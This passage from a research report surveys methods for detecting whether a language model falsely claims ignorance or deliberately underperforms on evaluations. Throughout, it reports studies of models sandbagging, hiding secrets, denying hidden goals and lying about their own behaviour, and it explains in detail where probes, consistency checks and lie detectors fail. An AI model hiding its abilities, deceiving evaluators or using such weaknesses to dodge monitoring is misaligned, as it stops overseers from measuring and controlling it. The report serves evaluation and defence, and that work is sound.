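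Refusal training could also cause the gap, if a model has learned to say "I don't know" instead of refusing. Refusals normally depend on the subject. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and found that their willingness to answer dangerous biology questions varied by more than 90 percentage points, while most answered the large majority of harmless ones. Developers therefore often intend a gap in refusals, but a gap in claims of ignorance is harder to explain that way, which is another reason to count the two separately.

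The gap is also more informative than the overall rate. *RefusalBench* (2026) makes this point about refusals, using the example of Kimi K2.6, which refused more often than any other model tested but barely distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones. Similarly, a model that says "I don't know" to a third of all questions is probably just cautious, but one that does so only on questions about pathogens needs investigating.

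The two sets of questions may also differ in ways other than average difficulty. The harmless questions may have been public for longer, so the model saw the answers in training, or the dangerous ones may depend on more recent research. If models from several other developers also claim ignorance more often on the dangerous set, the questions are the likely cause. If only one model does, the cause is probably that model or its training, and the evaluator can ask it the 70 questions again in a form that requires an answer.

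## Testing a claim of ignorance by further questions

The easiest way to test 70 claims of ignorance is to ask the same questions again without letting the model decline. If the model then gives wrong answers, the evaluator can change the wording, the setting or the task, while still relying only on what the model writes.

### Removing the option to decline

For the retest, the evaluator removes any "I don't know" option, shuffles the others and tells the model to give its best guess even if it is unsure. The model should still be able to reason before it picks a letter. Some models may still decline to answer, as the two Claude models mostly did in Kumar's experiment. If the evaluator can see the model's scores for the next word, the software can use the highest-scoring answer letter in place of a written answer, as it does for WMDP.

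Consider again the model that knows 160 of 200 four-option answers and says "I don't know" to all 160. On a retest of the whole exam, it could respond in three ways:

| What the model does | Expected score out of 200 | What the score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the answers it knows and guesses the rest | 170 | It knew the answers |
| Avoids the answers it knows and guesses the rest | 10 | It knew the answers and is hiding them |
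| Picks letters at random | 50 | It doesn't know the answers |

The last conclusion would be false. A model that knew nothing would also score about 50, so a score near chance fits real ignorance and careful concealment equally well.

Many results will fall between these extremes. Suppose the model with 70 claims of ignorance gets 45 of those questions right on the retest. Pure guessing would get 17 or 18 right on average, and between 8 and 27 about 99 times in 100, so luck doesn't explain 45. To estimate how many answers the model knew, the evaluator can assume it either knows an answer or guesses evenly among *k* options. If *P* is the share it gets right, the share it knows is (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*). With four options, that is (0.643 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 52%, which is about 37 of the 70 questions. The new answers also raise the model's total from 88 to 133 out of 200, or 66.5%, which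 is above the developer's 60% threshold.

The formula can mislead if the model has partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question, but knows none of the answers, would get half the questions right by guessing. According to the formula, it would know a third of the answers.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) suggests how an honest model behaves on such a retest. Qwen3-8B answered questions from documents it had looked up, and could decline when the documents didn't contain the answer. It was right on 54% of the questions it chose to answer. When the researchers made it answer the ones it had declined, it was right on only 11%. The answers were open-ended, so a guess was rarely right. If a model does about as well on the questions it declined as on the others, its claims of ignorance didn't reflect what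 it knew.

A retest can show that a claim of ignorance was false, but not that the model made it strategically. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar retest on true-or-false questions, from which the researchers removed an "Unknown" option that models had been choosing. Accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4% across six combinations of model and dataset. By the formula above, the models had known between 5% and 67% of the answers, about 32% overall. Nothing in the account suggests that they gained anything by choosing "Unknown". The option itself seems to have drawn them away from answers they knew.

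### What happens when a model tries to fail

A score far below chance would be the clearest sign of concealment, but small models rarely produce one. In the pilot mentioned earlier, Cacioli gave three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters 2,000 graduate-level questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each question had ten options, so guessing would get 10% right. The models had to reply with a single letter, as on a retest, and answered every question under four kinds of instruction, giving 24,000 answers in all. Cacioli preregistered the prediction that at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject would score significantly below chance when the prompt told the model to underperform deliberately. None did, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

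Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction to underperform and gave the same answer as before to 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. But they were able to avoid right answers when the prompt asked for the option least likely to be correct. Qwen's score then fell to 2.4% in economics, and Phi's fell to 3.0% in psychology and economics. The instruction to underperform evidently didn't lead them to find the right answer and avoid it.

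The third model, Llama-3-8B, did follow the instruction, but by favouring certain letters, choosing E for 32% of its answers and F for 26%. On physics questions where E was right, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points when it was told to do badly.

The wrong options at E and F might have been unusually tempting, so in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) Cacioli moved every option to a different position and repeated the test. Llama chose E 51% of the time in the original order and 50% after the move. With the options moved, it was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A. But it kept the same letter on only 37% of individual questions, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as proof that it was following position. Its overall preference for E, F and G still barely changed.

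More precise instructions didn't make models better at imitating ignorance. For *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026), Cacioli told two Llama models to work out the most likely answer and then choose a different one. One chose option I 99.9% of the time and the other 87.4%. Both also chose I when the prompt contained no question. Their scores were 9.9% and 12.8%, close to chance, so an evaluator who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the models knew nothing.

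It therefore makes sense to count how often the model chooses each letter, as well as how many answers it gets right. An uneven count doesn't prove concealment, because models favour some letters even when they aren't hiding anything. Phi chose J for 19% of its answers when it was trying to answer correctly. The count is more useful when compared with the same model's answers to harmless questions that it really can't answer. If the model spreads its guesses evenly on those questions but chooses E for half of the questions about pathogens, the difference needs explaining. Cacioli warns that the false-positive rate is unknown and that a more capable model might not show such a pattern.

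Larger models may be better at avoiding answers, as GPT-4o-mini was under Chaudhary's rewritten warnings. None of these experiments offered "I don't know" as an answer, so they show how a model might behave when an evaluator has ruled out that answer, but not whether it would claim ignorance if given the option.

### Which questions the model gets wrong

A model can also have a normal total score but a suspicious pattern of right and wrong answers. Item response theory, a method from human testing, gives each question a difficulty *b* and each test-taker an ability *θ*. The chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))), where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If *a* is 1.5, a model with an ability of 0 has a 95% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −2 and a 5% chance for one of difficulty 2. If a model keeps failing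 easy questions and passing hard ones, its pattern of answers is very unlikely under this formula. This method formalizes the earlier comparison, which grouped questions by how many other models could answer them. It can use the original exam, with each "I don't know" counted as a failure.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried this method on a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. On either all or some of the requests, they told the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. With the cut-off set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, the method caught at least 80% of the cases in which a model changed its behaviour on only some requests. To catch models that changed their behaviour on every request, they used a different test, which compares a model's ability with an earlier estimate.

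A model that denies knowing only about pathogens is closer to the first case, so the method might work on it. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured caution rather than knowledge, and a model would show the same pattern if its developer had removed pathogen research from the training data. A normal pattern is weak evidence of real ignorance, because a model that judges difficulty well could decline only the hard questions.

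Evaluators can also repeat the retest with reshuffled options and check whether the model gets the same questions right. A model that guesses on 70 questions should get only four or five of them right both times, while a model that imitates guessing by deliberately answering a fixed set of 17 correctly would get all 17 right both times. Partial knowledge could also make right answers repeat, and a model that made a new choice each time about which questions to miss would look like it was really guessing.

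### Recognising an answer instead of recalling it

Open-ended questions have no options to choose from, but the evaluator can propose an answer and ask the model whether it is right. For the cell culture with no sign of infection, the evaluator would suggest in one conversation that repeated thawing had spoiled the virus stock, and in another that the incubator was too warm. A model that knows the answer should accept the first and reject the second. Over many such pairs, a model that doesn't know the answers would do no better than chance, and neither would one that accepted or rejected everything.

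This also gives the model a claim to judge, which an answer of "I don't know" doesn't provide. The censored Chinese models were best at spotting false statements when the prompt attributed those statements to another model, so that wording is worth trying here.

A model that judges the proposals correctly might not have been able to answer unaided. It may reject a wrong proposal because the proposal is badly written or conflicts with basic biology. To limit this, specialists should write wrong answers that match the right ones in length and detail. Recognising the answer is also weaker evidence of a dangerous ability than recalling it, because a user with no list of proposals needs a model that can recall it. Performance at chance is no stronger evidence of real ignorance here than on the retest, because a model can also judge at random on purpose.

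### Asking the same question in different words

Consistency checks look for disagreement between a model's answers to the same question. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues designed one for sandbagging, called Cross-Context Consistency or C3, and describe it in *Same Question, Different Lies*. It has four steps:

1. Write several paraphrases of each question.
2. Have the model answer each one.
3. Use an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, to place answers with similar meanings close together.
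4. Measure the cosine distance between the answers, which is 0 if their lists of numbers point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The average distance is the score, and a high score counts as a sign of sandbagging.

The method doesn't require access to the model's activations or training on examples of sandbagging. It is based on the idea that a model that lacks an ability fails in the same way each time, while one that is pretending has to decide each time how to look weak. The researchers compare the pretending model to an employee who holds back to avoid extra work, but not always in the same place.

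In a companion study, *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, C3 caught 67% of sandbagging with a 5% false-positive rate. Detectors trained on the text of honest and deceptive answers caught only 2% once both kinds of answer came from the same model. C3's signal is real but weak for judging single answers. If it kept those rates on the earlier mix, it would flag about 50 of the 1,000 honest "I don't know" answers and seven of the 10 false ones, so only about one flag in eight would be correct.

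Inconsistent answers may also come from honest uncertainty. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) uses a different method, also called C3, which makes nearly the opposite assumption, that an answer the model has good grounds for should stay the same when the context changes. Across six benchmarks and 16 main models, consistent answers tended to be correct. The two findings can both be true, since a model may answer consistently about what it knows and what is far beyond it, but inconsistently about what lies in between. An evaluator should therefore compare the score on pathogen questions with the score on harmless questions that the model finds about equally hard.

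The bigger problem is that a model that always says "I don't know" gives identical replies. The distance between them is zero, which would count as a sign of honesty under C3. C3 can help only after the evaluator has got the model to commit to an answer, for example on the retest. If a paraphrase brings out the right answer, the evaluator no longer needs a distance score, because the answer shows that the model knew.

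### Changing the setting

A model that fails only when it recognises an exam should do better when the question doesn't look like one. The casual-wording test mentioned at the start of this report uses that idea. The experimenter rewrote WMDP's biosecurity questions as pairs of open-ended questions, one formal, like an exam question, and the other with the loose spelling and phrasing of a chat message. The experimenter dropped the multiple-choice options because they made the models suspect a test even when the wording was casual.

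Three models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, then answered 200 questions in each style. A system prompt told them to answer wrongly if a question looked like part of a developer's pre-release testing, and correctly if it looked like an ordinary user's. All three did at least 50% worse on the formal versions. Without that prompt, the wording made little difference. When the experimenter added a line to the casual questions saying they were part of an evaluation, accuracy again fell by at least 50%. GPT-5.2 did as well on the unlabelled casual questions as it did without the system prompt, so it apparently took them for ordinary users' questions.

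The prompt had told the models to treat the two styles differently, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how models behave without such a prompt. The experiment does show that the casual versions were convincing enough to get honest answers from models looking for a test. Newer models may be harder to convince, since GPT-6 Astra often writes that it is being tested.

The experimenter instructed the models to give wrong answers and left refusals out of the accuracy figures. To adapt the test, an evaluator would count claims of ignorance separately for each question style. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" to 70 formal questions, then answers 40 of them correctly when a user seems to be asking. Those 40 claims of ignorance were false, and the setting probably caused them. If the model gives the same non-answers in both styles, it may really be ignorant, but refusal training could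 also explain the result, since it depends on the subject and may be stricter with a stranger asking about viruses than with an examiner. The model may also have recognized the casual questions as a test.

Another easy variation is to ask the questions in a different language. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to do badly on mathematics questions in English and normally in any other language. A translated exam would expose those models. A model that hides its knowledge for its own reasons can't be expected to leave such a gap, but refusal training might, if most of the training examples were in English.

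### Models trained to keep a secret

Sometimes a model will reveal what it denies knowing if someone else starts the sentence. Cywiński and colleagues tested this on three kinds of model organism, all trained to use a piece of knowledge and to deny or conceal it when asked:

- **The secret word.** A version of Google's Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a word such as "gold", "moon" or "cloud", but never said it. The word itself appeared nowhere in its training data, so the model had to infer it.
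- **The hidden instruction.** A version of Llama 3.3 70B received each question along with an instruction in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. It would obey the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but not reveal it.
- **The user's gender.** Another version of Gemma gave advice that suited either a man or a woman, depending on its training, and said it didn't know the user's gender.

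The third is the closest to a false claim of ignorance, because the model says something false about what it knows. To check that the training had worked, the researchers gave each model a task that needed the secret. The models did much better than untrained versions and about as well as versions that had the secret in their prompt.

A smaller language model then acted as an auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it one exchange with the model that had the secret, along with the output of whichever method they were testing. It got one guess at the word or the gender and five at the hidden instruction. Another model scored how close the best of those five came.

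The most successful methods had the model continue text that led toward the secret. In the simplest, the researchers asked the model for its secret and started its reply with "My secret is:". In another, they had the model write the user's next message, beginning with "Yes, it's:". With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the hidden instruction and the user's gender. The result is more impressive for the instruction, because a blind guess at the gender would be right half the time.

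They did less well on the secret word, where methods that read the model's activations worked best. The researchers attributed this to the training, which had strongly suppressed the English word. Also asking for the word in another language noticeably improved the results. Activations were a less reliable guide for direct questions about the models' secrets. A model can decline such a question without representing the secret in its activations, and traces of the secret appeared in only some of the responses. This supports the earlier argument that declining may leave less evidence than giving a wrong answer.

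Other methods mostly failed, including adding random noise to the activations. Long prompts full of examples of assistants revealing secrets also mostly failed, although 16 example answers had worked well on the censored Chinese models. Cywiński and colleagues think the long prompts may have failed because their models could process only a limited amount of text at once.

An evaluator could begin a reply about the failed cell culture with "The culture showed no infection because" and let the model finish. An honest model would also finish the sentence, probably with something plausible and wrong, so the evaluator has to check the completion against the answer key. Completions that are right no more often than on harmless questions the model really can't answer support real ignorance. But training may have suppressed the particular words, as it did with the secret word. Having the model write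 the user's side also depends on how the model sees itself. This method didn't expose the test models in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, probably because those models had little sense of being sandbaggers, according to *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a commentary by the researchers. An outside evaluator may also lack the access needed for either method.

### Tasks that need the knowledge

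A model may deny knowing a fact and still act on it. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user was a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing which. They then asked for a French translation of a first-person sentence about going to a bakery. French verbs and adjectives can change with the speaker's gender. One model used the feminine forms without comment, but said it had no information about the user's gender when asked directly.

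Such tasks also show how deeply a model holds a belief. On a range of indirect tasks, Cooney and colleagues' two base models used the gender they had been trained on in 60% and 78% of cases. When the researchers gave the tasks to the 2025 secret-keeping models, the one trained to believe that the user was female assumed a man 23% of the time. That model may have learned a way of answering certain questions rather than a general belief, which makes it harder to say how well the methods that worked on it would work on a model with firmer knowledge.

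For the virus example, the evaluator could ask for a plan to store a harmless virus for a month of experiments. A model that divides the stock into single-use portions and explains that thawing damages the virus knows the fact it needed for the exam question. A plan without the explanation is weaker evidence, because the model may have copied a standard routine without knowing the reason. The evaluator could also plant a mistake in the task, such as a procedure that thaws the same tube every morning, to see whether the model corrects it.

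A single failure is weak evidence of ignorance. Even a model that held the belief used it only 60% to 78% of the time, partly because the tasks could often be done without it. But if a model uses a fact in 60% of the tasks where it is relevant, and the outcomes are independent, it will miss five in a row only about once in 100 times. Repeated failure on varied tasks is therefore better evidence of real ignorance than failure on a retest, because a model hiding the fact would have to recognize each time that the task depended on it. Specialists have to write several tasks for each fact, so evaluators may want to reserve this method for the questions that matter most.

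### Follow-up questions and confessions

Lying may also change how a model answers the next question, even one on a different subject. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, asked a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after each suspected lie. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the answers whether the model had just lied. The training data included only lies that GPT-3.5 told on instruction, but the classifier also worked on other models, including some that the researchers had fine-tuned to lie. The evaluator doesn't need to know the right answer to the original question, which would make the method attractive for questions at the edge of human knowledge.

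Asking follow-up questions seems to work badly on denials of knowledge. Cooney and colleagues tested a version of this method with 50 questions. Its balanced accuracy was 85% when models were instructed to lie about trivia. It was 50%, no better than chance, on models trained to hide a behaviour or belief, including those that denied knowing the user's gender. Training doesn't fully explain the poor result, because the method was also near chance when a prompt told a model to hide the user's gender. A verdict of "honest" from this test is therefore very weak support for a claim of ignorance.

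A language model that read the whole transcript, including the reasoning, did much better on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 82%. That figure is inflated because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. A model that controls its reasoning as well as GPT-6 Astra does might not reveal its belief there.

The evaluator can also ask the model whether it told the truth. A denial is weak evidence, since o3 has failed questions on purpose and then denied it. Confessions aren't reliable either. Cooney and colleagues found signs that Llama 3.3 70B is poor at reporting on itself, and when preparing examples for one of their detectors, they had to discard cases in which an honest model confessed to lying.

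Training can improve a model's answers to this question, though not enough. Anthropic collected lies from open-weight models in 12 settings and fine-tuned the same models to say whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in the training, but it was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, and simply asking a larger model often worked better. A false claim of ignorance on a virology exam would be a new kind of lie for most such detectors.

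An evaluator can return to the point just after the model said "I don't know" and try a different follow-up each time. One might ask for a best guess, another for the part of the problem the model does understand, and a third whether it held anything back. The model doesn't remember the other attempts, so it can't use them to keep its answers consistent. If it admits to holding something back, the evaluator should also ask for the answer. A right answer confirms that the model knew, but a model that confesses and still can't answer may only be agreeing with the person asking.

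## Looking inside the model for withheld knowledge

If further questions produce no correct answers, the model may lack the knowledge or may be hiding it well. An evaluator with access to the model's activations can search them for the knowledge, or change them and see whether the model then answers correctly. Both approaches have exposed models that give wrong answers on purpose. Researchers have done much less work on models that decline to answer.

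### How a model comes to write "I don't know"

A model that has only learned to continue text tends to guess. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with pickleball. In a chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. In a 2025 study on their research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers traced this behaviour by breaking the model's activations into "features", each corresponding to a recognisable concept, and working out which features strengthen or weaken others.

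"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a group of "can't answer" features that are on by default when a user addresses the assistant. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features, and familiar subjects switch them off. For example, when the model was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and it replied "Basketball".

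The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they strengthened the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin. When they weakened those features, it sometimes sounded unsure about Jordan. But strengthening the "unknown name" features didn't make it decline to answer the question about Jordan, and most of the effects needed changes much larger than the features' normal activity. The researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

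A model can also recognise a subject without knowing the answer. When the researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, probably because his name was familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar mechanism in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They looked for directions in the activations that separate the two groups. A direction is a fixed set of weights that combines the activations into a single number. One direction was active almost only for known entities, and another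 almost only for unknown ones.

Adding the "unknown" direction to the activations made the smaller model decline nearly every question. It normally answers that the basketball player LeBron James was born in Akron, Ohio, but with the direction added it falsely claimed ignorance, replying that it couldn't provide personal details like birthplaces. The effect was weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

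### What a false claim might look like

When a model doesn't know about a subject, its "known answer" features should be inactive, so the "can't answer" features stay on by default. If the model recognises the subject but denies knowing about it, the "known answer" features might be active while something else keeps the "can't answer" features on. An evaluator could look for that combination.

The features that keep "can't answer" active might also show why the model declined. Anthropic's researchers found that open refusals involve different features. Features for particular dangers, such as bombs, feed into general "harmful request" features. If these features produced an "I don't know" about a virus, refusal training would be a likely cause. If features related to tests or restrictions produced it, the evaluator would have more reason to suspect a strategic denial.

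A false claim of ignorance might also look the same inside the model as an honest one. In the LeBron James example, the change made the rest of the model process a familiar player as unfamiliar. If training did the same for dangerous viruses, an evaluator would find the "unknown" direction active and might conclude that the model had no knowledge of them. Active "known" features would be weak evidence too, because a model can recognise a virus's name without having the knowledge to explain why a particular experiment with it failed.

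Nobody appears to have published a check for these patterns in a model that falsely claims ignorance. The nearest evidence comes from the models that chose "Unknown" on true-or-false questions they could often answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* also used a probe to look for the right answer inside those models. When the probe gave an answer, it was right 52% of the time, no better than chance. The retest without the "Unknown" option gave much better evidence that the models had the knowledge to answer.

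### Probes that look for the answer

To train a linear probe, researchers start with examples they can label, such as true and false statements. They run each one through the model and save the activations at a chosen layer, one of the dozens of processing steps between input and output. Training adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model, so that the weighted total of the activations, *s*, is high for true statements and low for false ones. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)) turns *s* into a probability that the statement is true. Researchers then test the probe on new examples.

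The labels determine what the probe is trained to detect. If they mark which answers are right, an evaluator can use the probe to look for the answer and check the result against the key. A probe trained on labels for deceptive responses can only indicate deception, so the evaluator has no answer to check.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested answer probes on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes recovered the right answers from the activations even when "Bob" was present and the problems were harder than those in the probes' training data. The probes worked because the models' middle layers represented the right answer the same way with or without "Bob". A separate method, which looked for unusual activations, detected the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.94. These models always gave an answer,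 though, and a model that declines to answer may be less likely to compute the right one.

The closest evidence on models declining to answer comes from Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*. They asked three small open-weight models for figures such as a country's average IQ or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation, which the models tend not to give because the request seems harmful or the answer too uncertain. They obtained answers with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusal. They then gave the model a harmless sentence, such as "This document describes" followed by the country's name, and trained a probe to predict the jailbroken answer from the model's activations.

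The probes often worked. Their predictions for the average IQ of countries had a correlation above 0.8 with the jailbroken answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. For most questions about occupations, the correlation was about 0.7 in the largest model and lower in the other two. Some probes also worked when researchers trained them only on the base model, the version before developers teach a model to chat and refuse. Refusal training evidently left some of the information in place.

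However, the probes predicted a model's answers under a jailbreak rather than the truth, and many of the questions have no reliable answer. A probe might also predict the figure for a country from something related, such as its wealth, even if the model has not stored the figure. The probes usually did better on activations from the jailbreak prompt itself. Shrivastava and Holtzman say this may mean that the models partly made up their answers. But when the models were asked to compare two occupations, their choices sometimes closely matched the probes' predictions, so the models may use this information.

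To show that a model knows more than it writes, an evaluator also has to rule out simpler explanations for a probe's success. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten simple measurements of the visible answer predicted its correctness at least as well as probes did. The paper avoids this problem with a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model sees a proposed final position, which can't be judged without following the moves. On long paths, which the model couldn't follow silently, the probe scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, and the model's own output scored 0.54. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the output 0.59, so the activations held information that the output didn't show.

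An evaluator could adapt this to the 70 claims of ignorance. First, the evaluator trains a probe to recognise right answers to harmless questions. Then the model reads each pathogen question four times, once with each answer option, and the evaluator records which option the probe scores highest. If the probe picks the right option on 45 of the 70 questions, when chance would give 17 or 18, the model probably holds much of the knowledge. The evaluator should also check that the probe does no better than chance when the model sees the options without the questions, and on harmless questions that the model really can't answer.

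### Probes that look for deception

A deception probe needs no answer key once trained, which would help with questions at the edge of human knowledge. In a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, linear probes separated deceptive responses from honest ones with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on test sets that included sandbagging. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures but also gives several reasons to doubt such high scores.

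A sandbagging probe may be reacting to what the model writes. If a model writes that it will choose a wrong answer, its activations will reflect those words, and anyone reading the text could detect the deception without a probe. Soopal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Boxo and colleagues in which a probe's AUROC was 0.94 in general but 0.57 on model organisms that never stated their intention in text. An evaluator should test a probe on models that don't write down their plans, and compare its results with those of a reader who sees only the text. A bare "I don't know" contains no such plan, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how well a probe would detect false claims of ignorance.

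A detector can also learn which model produced an answer instead of whether the answer is deceptive. The text detectors of Lin and colleagues caught 89% of deceptive answers when the answers came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when every answer came from the same model. They could also reliably separate one model's honest answers from another's, which shows that they were recognising the model rather than the deception. Probes could have the same flaw. Tests should therefore compare honest and deceptive answers from the same model, and check that the detector finds no difference between two sets of honest answers. For claims of ignorance, this means collecting honest "I don't know" answers from the model under test.

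Fine-tuning also leaves traces that can cause a probe to flag a model as sandbagging when it isn't. Soopal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-3B to fail mathematics problems when the prompt contained a marker for an audit. The first version's accuracy was 54% without the marker and 2% with it. A probe trained to distinguish this version from the original model also perfectly distinguished a retrained version from the original. But it flagged at least 99% of examples from two models that the researchers had fine-tuned without any sandbagging, because it had learned to detect fine-tuning.

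The obvious remedy is to train the probe on a sandbagging model and a harmless twin with nearly the same fine-tuning. The probe worked perfectly on the pair used for training, but on three new pairs made by repeating the fine-tuning, its AUROCs were 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489. The first two are far below 0.5, which means the probe usually ranked the harmless model as more suspicious in those pairs. Training on several pairs at once helped, but the probe still met the researchers' standard on only one of five new pairs, or two of five when they used three kinds of harmless twin. A probe therefore has to work on models from new fine-tuning runs, as well as on new questions.

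A less obvious problem is that when researchers create lies by telling a model to lie, a probe may detect the instruction instead of the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers examples where half the instructions are to lie and half are to be honest. It gives the rate at which the instruction matches the label "the model lied" as ½[(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*ₗ], where *d*ₕ is how often the model lies when told to be honest and *d*ₗ is how often it lies when told to lie. If the model always obeys, the rate is 1, so a probe that detects only the instruction gets a perfect score. If the model lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 70% when told to lie, the rate is 0.8, and the other 20% of examples can show whether the probe detects the instruction or the lie. In the study's game, probes with this flaw didn't consistently rank the model's actual lies above its honest answers.

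*White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging* reports that the UK AI Security Institute also got very positive first results with internal methods, but that later results were less positive. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, deception probes detected one sandbagging model but missed another.

Some methods look for anything unusual, not specifically for deception. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that flagged ordinary multiple-choice questions as highly anomalous for a Gemma 2 model that deliberately fails them. An evaluator could use this result to decide which subject to examine more closely. However, removing a model's knowledge of pathogens during development might cause a similar anomaly without any deception.

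### Detecting a false denial

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) provides the best evidence that probes can detect a model's false statements about itself. The researchers compared two model organisms that gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, though only one had it. They removed the models' reasoning, so the text gave no sign of which denial was false. Their probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At the chosen cut-off, it caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones.

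Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective in this setting. Hollinsworth and colleagues used more complex probes and much more training data (163,016 conversations in 28 groups). Their most powerful probe is a small neural network that combines activations from several layers and many words. In almost all the training examples, the conversation alone showed whether the model's statement was false, for instance because it contradicted an earlier fact. The probes' success on hidden goals therefore didn't come just from training on similar cases.

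The probes also use a follow-up question that would work after a claim of ignorance. The researchers add "Did you respond truthfully?" to the conversation and write the model's reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They run the probe on both versions and subtract one score from the other. This removes the effect of anything that raises both scores equally, such as a suspicious-sounding subject.

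The two model organisms were different fine-tuned models, so differences between them unrelated to lying could have contributed to the result. A related test distinguished conversations about a model's true hidden goal from conversations about other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997, which makes such differences a less likely explanation.

However, a hidden goal may be easier to detect than a hidden fact. In their circuit-tracing study, Anthropic's researchers examined a model they had trained to seek high scores from a flawed scoring system and to conceal that goal when asked. A feature representing the system's flaws was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, whatever the subject. Knowledge about thawing virus stocks is unlikely to be active all the time, and it might not be active even when the model denies having it.

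Even at the rates Hollinsworth and colleagues report, the probe would raise many false alarms. Given 1,000 honest "I don't know" answers and 10 false ones, it would catch about nine of the false ones and wrongly flag 30 honest ones, so only about one flag in four would be right. A flag would be a good reason to question the model further on that subject, but not enough to call the answer false.

### Detectors that reply in words

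Researchers can train a model to report what it has hidden, instead of calculating a score from activations. The fine-tuned lie detectors described earlier, from *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), are copies of the model that told the lies. The researchers counted it as a lie when a model denied knowledge or an ability that it clearly had, so their results are directly relevant to false claims of ignorance.

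Detectors trained only on other kinds of lies almost never caught sandbagging. Training them on examples of models falsely denying that they could draw with text characters helped them recognise sandbagging at chess. In the chess test, the model was told it would be permanently shut down if its rating passed a certain level. Developers might therefore do better to train detectors on false denials about harmless subjects than on lies in general.

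The researchers suspect that the detector had learned what a claim of inability looks like instead of what makes it false. If so, it would also flag honest admissions of ignorance, so the training and test data should include plenty of those. It can also be hard to tell a lie from confusion when labeling examples. About a quarter of the labels changed after an automatic judge reviewed the examples. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may be unable to inspect the cause of its own answer, in which case training can't teach it to report that cause.

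An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. An evaluator could ask it whether the model is holding something back. According to Soopal and colleagues, Agarwal and Agarwal found in 2026 that activation oracles detected sandbagging that came from a prompt, but gave only a weak signal for a model fine-tuned to sandbag. They had no harmlessly fine-tuned model for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether that signal came from the sandbagging or the fine-tuning. The success on prompted models is also limited evidence that oracles can detect sandbagging itself, because the oracle may simply detect the instruction to sandbag, which is in the text the model has just processed.

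*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes small sets of extra weights that make a model report behaviours it has learned. The adapters increased reports of sandbagging in two of the known sandbaggers from the auditing game. The researchers had no harmless version of the same base model to compare, and they say they can't conclude that the method detects sandbagging. The comparison matters because ordinary models can also say they sandbag. Cooney and colleagues found that ordinary Llama 3.3 70B wrongly said yes to three of 11 questions about whether it sandbagged, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to six. Some known sandbaggers denied sandbagging.

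### Adding noise to the weights

Random changes to a model's weights usually make it worse, but they can raise the score of a model that is underperforming on purpose. *Sandbag Detection through Model Impairment*, by Tice, Kreer and colleagues, suggests that deliberate underperformance makes a model's behavior more complex and may be less stable. If so, small random changes could disrupt the underperformance before they damage the model's knowledge.

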